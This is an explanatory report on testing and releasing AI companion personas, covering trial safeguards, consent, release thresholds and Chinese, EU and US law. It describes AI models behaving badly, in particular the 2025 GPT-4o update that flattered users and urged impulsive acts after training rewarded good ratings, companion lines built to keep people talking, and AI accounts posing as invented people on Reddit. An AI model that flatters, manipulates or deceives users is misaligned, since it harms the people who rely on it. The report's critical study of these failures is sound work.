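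Software can search for people in danger, but most of its alarms will be false because real cases are rare. OpenAI makes this point when it compares its own estimates to tests for rare diseases. Suppose the software catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In one week it would flag about 4 people in danger and 30 who are not. A small team of clinicians could telephone all 34, so during a trial it is better to accept false alarms than to raise the threshold and miss someone.

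The month-long trials relied on simpler measures. Kirk and colleagues gave every conversation a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extreme cases and found none; the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. Neither result is very reassuring about dependence, since someone fond of a companion has no reason to report it, and someone can lose sleep over even a short conversation.

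Before the trial, the company should also screen people with the full PHQ-9, which includes a question about self-harm, and decide what will prompt staff to act. The rules for the voice companion might look like this.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Any sign of intent to self-harm | A clinician contacts the person the same day |
| A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, up by at least 5 points | A clinician calls within two days and discusses whether to continue |
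| Talking an hour past the planned bedtime on five nights in a week | A researcher asks how she is and reminds her that she can stop without losing pay |

Cutting off access to the companion at the first warning sign could itself cause distress, so the clinician could offer to end it gradually. A call about sleep may also improve the sleep the trial is measuring, so the company should count a person as harmed on the day she reaches the threshold for harm, even if she recovers after the call.

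Other rules determine when to stop the whole trial. Medical trials often have a monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor, which sees each group's results while the trial is running. If the committee tests for a difference five times at p < 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%, so committees usually require much stronger evidence at the early looks.

Suppose equal numbers of people use the warm and neutral versions, and after two weeks, ten people using the warm version and two using the neutral one have become seriously depressed. If both versions carried the same risk, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This evidence is too weak to be conclusive at one of five looks at the data, but the committee might reasonably stop recruiting and ask clinicians to review the twelve cases. It can require less evidence to stop for harm than to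 declare a version safe, because stopping a trial too early costs the company money, while continuing too long could damage participants' health.

### Debriefing and support after access ends

Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants every week. Those who discussed emotional topics received links to health information from the National Health Service, and those who debated policy received balanced news coverage. At the end of the study, everyone received an explanation of its aims and reading on relationships with AI and whether AI might be conscious. Fang and colleagues listed mental health resources in the consent form and at the end of every survey, and took participants through an off-boarding procedure when the trial ended.

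Measures to protect participants are sensible, but they can also change the result. A participant who reads weekly advice on looking after her mental health may cope better with a clingy AI companion than a customer who gets no such advice. The company should give all groups the same material and remember that its customers may do worse than its participants.

Kirk and colleagues last measured the month-long group on the day the conversations ended, so they couldn't tell whether the explanation helped people in the following weeks. The voice companion's trial has a survey a month after access ends, but someone who is struggling shouldn't have to wait for it. A researcher could call everyone who was sleeping badly or reported strong sadness in the final week, and keep a telephone line open until the survey. Participants could also save their conversations before losing access.

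The debriefing should explain the goodnight line and tell people which version they had. Some will be embarrassed to have felt guilty about leaving a program. Telling them how many others felt the same would help.

### Minors and people in crisis

Neither month-long trial accepted anyone under 18, but children still use the products. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship.

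For decades, medical researchers left children out of drug trials to protect them, so doctors had to guess children's doses from trials in adults. Similarly, if teenagers are going to use an AI companion anyway, a supervised trial with a few hundred of them may do less harm than an unsupervised release to millions.

Children are less able than adults to judge what they are agreeing to, and the parent who gives permission doesn't bear the risk of becoming attached. American federal rules, where they apply, normally require both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, the rules generally allow no more than a minor increase over the risks of everyday life. A month with a persona that the company suspects of causing dependence would be hard to keep within that limit.

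If an app is for adults only, the company should test whether its age check works instead of testing the persona on children. If the app will admit teenagers, the company could start with simulated users and expert testers, fix any problems they find, and then have teenagers try the version it considers safest in short, supervised sessions.

Whether to include people in crisis is a harder choice, because every companion app will have some among its users. Asking them about suicide appears to be safe. In a 2014 review, Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. But assigning a suicidal person to use an untested companion for weeks is a much greater intervention than asking a question.

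In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder, but excluded people with active suicidal thoughts. Staff read the conversations afterwards and stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a participant and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had said. A persona trial could use the same safeguards with lonely or mildly depressed adults. Excluding them would make the trial safer, but the company would have no evidence about some of its most likely customers.

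### Experiments without consent

A company with millions of users can avoid recruitment by changing the persona for some of them and measuring the effect. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, hiding some posts that contained positive or negative words. The users' own posts shifted in the same emotional direction as their feeds, by at most about one word in a thousand. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the experiment in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Many people were furious, and the journal published an expression of concern. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it.

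Defenders of such experiments point out that Facebook could have made either change for everybody without asking anyone. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues showed that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The defenders' argument is reasonable for harmless changes. A company that doesn't know which of two menus is clearer wrongs nobody by showing each to half of its users. But if a company tests the warm persona because it suspects that it causes dependence, the company already has a reason to think that one group may be worse off, and the people in that group should have a chance to refuse.

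The Reddit experiment that became public in 2025 was closer to a persona test. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments over several months in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with invented histories, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the researchers decided not to publish.

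Users of an AI companion at least know that they are talking to software. But they confide in it more than strangers in a debating forum confide in each other, and they can't object to an experiment they don't know about. Accepting the terms of service months earlier is poor evidence that they would agree to let the company test how guilty they can feel at bedtime.

### Rules in China and the European Union

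Some governments now regulate this kind of research. In China, ten government departments adopted ethics review rules for AI in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The rules, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, require companies whose AI work may raise ethical risks to submit a plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan to a committee. Small companies can use an outside service centre. At least five members must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to decide. It must then check on approved work at least once a year, and can suspend it.

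Some projects also need a second review by government-appointed experts, which can take another 30 days and brings checks every six months. These projects include "human–machine integration systems" that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. China Electronics News repeats this category without explaining whether it includes companions. It may refer to devices joined to the body, since CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* lists invasive brain-computer interfaces among the research topics that needed review under China's earlier rules. Still, officials see companions as a risk. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as one of two examples of why the country needs such reviews.

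The uncertainty matters less for a trial with volunteers, because the earlier rules already require review of research with human participants (*(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by ETO AGORA). China's separate rules on launching companion services apply to services for the public, so internal and research use would probably fall outside them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A trial with several thousand members of the public might not fit that exception as clearly.

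European Union data protection law gives special protection to health information, and a company running a trial would usually need explicit consent to use it. A skin conductance recording may reveal little about a person's health on its own, but it becomes part of a health record when combined with her PHQ-9 answers and a transcript about her depression. The simplest course is to treat all of this as health data and delete it when it is no longer needed for the analysis.

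The EU's AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. This covers software that guesses from a user's tone of voice that she is sad, but not software that guesses it from her typed words. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a home trial of a companion that recognises emotion from the voice could need informed consent under the AI Act as well as under data protection law.

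The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Game studios often test unfinished work on their own staff, who are nearby and already bound to secrecy. A company that tested a persona this way, using a camera or microphone to label its employees' feelings, might break that ban. Employees might also find it hard to refuse to take part.

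## Deciding whether to release the persona

Test results rarely all support the same decision about releasing a persona. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most of its evidence favoured release, but a few testers had doubts, which turned out to be justified.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

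Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, checked it against safety rules and A/B tested it with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

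OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

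OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its research on emotional reliance did not yet inform release decisions. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all of these. Because training had rewarded good ratings, the A/B test partly measured whether the model had learned to please people. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

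A simple test would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI could have given both versions a few hundred descriptions of quarrels in which outsiders had sided against the user, and counted how often each version took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues later ran a similar test on other models.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, even if the only evidence was "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its first account also included a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That would be an improvement, but it could still miss harm, because a user can be satisfied for months with a companion that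 is keeping her from her friends.

OpenAI has since made some of these changes. It reported results from a sycophancy test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and that October it added emotional reliance to its standard testing for new models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an expert's unease has ever stopped a launch, because companies seldom announce personas they decided not to release.

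OpenAI released the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol after a reassuring live test, despite the poor self-harm result with simulated users described earlier. This may well have been right, but it looks a little like the April 2025 decision, because a live test again outweighed a warning.

### Setting the rules before the results arrive

OpenAI asked whether a few testers' doubts should delay the update when it already had good results. A company will find it easier to judge results fairly if it decides beforehand what would stop a release, because people who have spent months on a persona can usually find a reason to discount a bad result.

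The company first has to decide which harms can block a release on their own. It could instead combine all the measures into one weighted score, which is convenient but lets enjoyment offset harm. For a companion persona, the harms that block a release might be encouragement of self-harm, manipulation that changes what people do, lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down on use, and a fall in wellbeing.

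The list of tests that can block release should be short, because a harmless persona can fail a test by chance. If a harmless persona has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). A company that wants more blocking tests needs a larger trial, so that a harmless persona is more likely to pass each one.

For each harm, the company then sets a margin, the largest increase over the current persona that it would accept. Drug researchers do the same in non-inferiority trials, which are used to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval is on the safe side of the margin. This is much stricter than requiring "no significant difference",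 which a company can get for almost any persona by testing too few people.

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so the company should express it as a number of people. If the company accepts a rise of two percentage points in the share of users who lose sleep, it accepts that up to 20,000 more people in every million users will lose sleep. Clinicians and people who use companion apps should help choose the margin.

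Small margins can also add up. If each update is allowed to be two points worse than the one before, five updates could make the persona ten points worse without any single update failing. The company should therefore keep comparing new versions with one fixed version, and occasionally with no companion.

A team can set a procedure for acting on experts' unease even though it can't set a numerical margin for it. The experts write down their worries before seeing the A/B results, and if two of them independently describe the same problem, the release waits until someone has built a test for it. This might not have prevented OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, since its testers were worried about tone and the resulting test could have measured only that, but it would have given the testers a few more days with the model.

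The rules should also name the person who can overrule a failed test. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the number of users, and they should have to give written reasons to the board or an outside reviewer. Delaying a persona that passed can be easier than releasing one that failed. A company might let any clinician on the team delay a release for a week, but let nobody release a persona that has encouraged self-harm.

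### The rules applied to the two companions

Suppose the company with the warm and neutral voice companions has finished its trial, with 1,500 people in each group and the neutral version as the reference. The company set its margins before the trial began. These are the invented results at the end of week 6.

| Measure | Warm | Neutral | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
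| In bed an hour late on five nights a week | 6.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 points (0.4 to 3.6) | +2 points | Fails |
| Tried to cut down and failed | 3.0% | 2.4% | +0.6 points (−0.6 to 1.8) | +1.5 points | Fails |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, out of 100) | 61.0 | 60.5 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | −2 | Passes |
| Enjoyment (out of 100) | 72 | 65 | +7 (5 to 9) | None | Cannot block or excuse |

The warm version fails on two measures, for different reasons. It clearly makes more people late to bed, since the whole interval is above zero. On failed attempts to cut down, the evidence is too uncertain for it to pass. With 3,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of −0.2 to 1.4 points for failed attempts, and the warm version would pass on that measure. It would still fail on bedtimes, where the interval would be 0.9 to 3.1 points.

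Suppose the company also ran the goodnight experiment described earlier and found that people talked six minutes further past their planned bedtime on evenings when the companion added "I'll miss you". The company had already decided that the companion must not keep people up with false claims about feelings, so it removes the line.

The company can't assume that the revision solves the problem with bedtimes, so it has to repeat the test with the revised version. If that version is really no worse than the neutral one, the company needs about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below two points.

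Meanwhile, the company can consider releasing the neutral version, which is compared with people who had no companion. Of those people, 3.8% were regularly late to bed and their average wellbeing was 60.8, so the neutral version passes on both measures. People without a companion can't try to cut down on one, so the company needs an absolute limit for that harm. If it had set the limit at 4%, the neutral version would pass, because its interval runs from 1.6% to 3.2%.

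### Releasing in stages

Passing a trial is a reason to release the persona to a few customers first. In a staged release, the company might start with 10,000 people, then 100,000, then everyone, checking the results before each step. This limits how many people a mistake can hurt and gives the company its first real chance to count rare harms. A problem that affects 0.15% of users would probably appear in two or three of the 1,500 people who tried one version in the trial, but in about 15 of the first 10,000 customers and 150 of the first 100,000.

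A staged release helps only if the company measures the right things for long enough. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, but it measured what people liked. Some problems appear within days, as the flattery did, but attachment took weeks to grow in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The first stage for a companion should therefore last at least six weeks.

Before the stage begins, the company should write down what it expects to see. Suppose the revised warm version passes its second trial, in which 4.3% of its users regularly go to bed late, compared with 3.9% for the neutral version. The company then gives each version to 5,000 customers, chosen at random from those who agreed to take part. After six weeks, the live figures are 6.5% for the warm version and 6.1% for the neutral version.

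The forecast was right about the difference between the two personas, which is still 0.4 points (−0.6 to 1.4), but wrong about the app as a whole. Customers may just go to sleep later than the trial participants did, or the trial may have missed something that keeps customers up. Comparing customers with people still on a waiting list would help the company find out which, and it shouldn't expand the release until it knows. If it had given all 10,000 customers the warm version, it could easily have blamed the persona for the whole rise.

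A company should also check its forecasts from simulated conversations against live data. GPT-5.4 gave replies encouraging dependence at three times the rate OpenAI had forecast, so a company might decide in advance to pause if the live rate reaches twice its forecast. Volunteers who try an early version, like those OpenAI planned to recruit, can help find faults, but they tend to be enthusiasts, so they are less useful for estimating rates.

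Outsiders can check a company's claims after release too. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* that a watchdog group had found that some of ChatGPT for Teens' protections for children did not work as intended.

The company should keep the old version running at every stage and practise switching back to it. Switching back is easiest early on, because withdrawing a persona that people have grown attached to can itself cause distress. OpenAI reversed its update within days. A company that makes AI companions and discovers a problem after six months may have to change the persona gradually and warn people first.

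### Engagement and the benefits of warmth

Most companies also have targets for engagement, such as daily users or time spent in the app. In August 2025, OpenAI stated that it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they spent. That November, the New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These positions don't necessarily conflict, since people can come back every day for good reasons, but a team with such a goal will find it hard to choose the persona that people use less often.

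Engagement targets are not always bad for users. The studies of video games found almost no link between hours played and wellbeing, and a companion can only comfort people who use it. A company also has to earn enough to keep the service running. The experiments on goodbyes suggest that the danger comes when a company uses engagement to choose between individual lines of the persona's dialogue. A sensible compromise is to use engagement only to choose between versions that have already passed the tests for harm.

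The more serious objection to strict release rules is that they consider only harm. A company that blocks every persona with a measurable drawback will end up with a bland one, and lonely people will have nothing warm to talk to. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, makes the related argument that governments should look at how to support people who seek social comfort, not just at misuse of the technology. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, wants safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools.

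Pleasure and comfort are real benefits, and the company should report them alongside the harms. But the month-long trials found no detectable gain in wellbeing from a warmer persona, so the main benefit a company can demonstrate is that people enjoy the conversations more.

In the invented trial, warmth raises average enjoyment by seven points and makes two more people in every hundred regularly late to bed. Some people would accept that exchange, and no statistical method can prove them wrong. But the people who enjoy the warmth and the people who lose sleep may be different people, and the first group's enjoyment doesn't compensate the second. The company also doesn't have to choose between the two existing versions. It would do better to remove the lines that keep people up and measure how much of the enjoyment remains than to release the warm version because of the seven-point gain.

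The company could instead let adults choose how warm the persona is. This respects their judgement, but the people who choose the warmest setting may be the loneliest. A trial that assigned warmth at random could therefore understate the harm to them, so the company would need to follow them separately.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws that apply to AI companions requires a company to run a trial or otherwise measure how its persona affects people's wellbeing or dependence, but several forbid the harms that such a trial would test for.

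China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, are the most detailed, and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not induce emotional dependence by pandering to users in ways that damage their real relationships, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. They also may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. A companion that answers a goodbye with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would be hard to defend under this rule.

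A provider must also carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. According to Latham & Watkins, it has to do this before launching a companion service or adding such features to an existing one, after a major technical change, and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment must cover:

- safety measures and the handling of training data
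- how the provider identifies users in extreme situations and responds to them
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service
- protections for minors and elderly people
- complaints, and the correction of major safety problems

Before a first launch, a company has no customer numbers or complaints to report, so the assessment will mostly describe precautions. The company could complete it without asking anyone how the companion made them feel.

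*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. The final rules require a pop-up reminder when a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, but no longer include the general requirement to assess it. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), see gaps in the final rules and propose evaluating risks in advance in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. Technical standards, which China often uses to fill in the details of its AI rules, could still add such an evaluation.

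The highest fine specific to these rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, far less than the $450,000 in participant payments for the trial described earlier. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check that it has done its assessment. These measures probably matter more than the fine. Some companies withdrew features before the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that Doubao and Qwen were removing user-created characters, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Yuanbao was also suspending such features.

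California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. This comes closest to requiring companies to measure how users are doing, but counting the users who express suicidal thoughts can't show whether the persona made them better or worse.

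Singer and Sheehan point out that California relies largely on people suing for damages, while China relies on regulators. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for harm before its users find it. Unless the law requires testing, the threat may also discourage the company from looking, because a test that found harm could become evidence against it in court.

Other states are following California. More than 35 have introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven have enacted rules on how chatbots deal with minors, according to MLex (2026). In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin of Fudan University compares China's draft with the laws of California and New York and concludes that the American laws leave most of the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm.

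The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked the most direct questions about testing. In September 2025 it sent its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI. The companies had to describe how they had assessed negative effects before releasing each version. This included which effects they looked for, which metrics and thresholds they used, which safeguards they rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved the release. They also had to submit any research linking the product to harm or to longer use.

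These orders require companies to disclose the tests they ran, but not to run any. The FTC issued them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Even so, any company could use the questions as a template for its own release records. A company that can't name the threshold a persona had to meet or the person who approved the persona probably didn't have a proper release process.

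The FTC has yet to publish its findings. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that companies were cooperating and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He wanted to understand the market before taking companies to court, but the market is already changing. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Several families had sued the company after their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Also in October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate inquiry into safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

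The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or only the effect. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban may apply even if a system learned the technique in training without anyone intending it. A second ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That list doesn't include loneliness, though a regulator might argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

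Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so fines give European regulators much more leverage than they give Chinese ones. But the Act doesn't say how to establish that a chatbot changed someone's decision. A company accused of keeping people up with "I'll miss you" would be in a much stronger position if it had already compared how late users stayed up after that message and after a plain goodnight.
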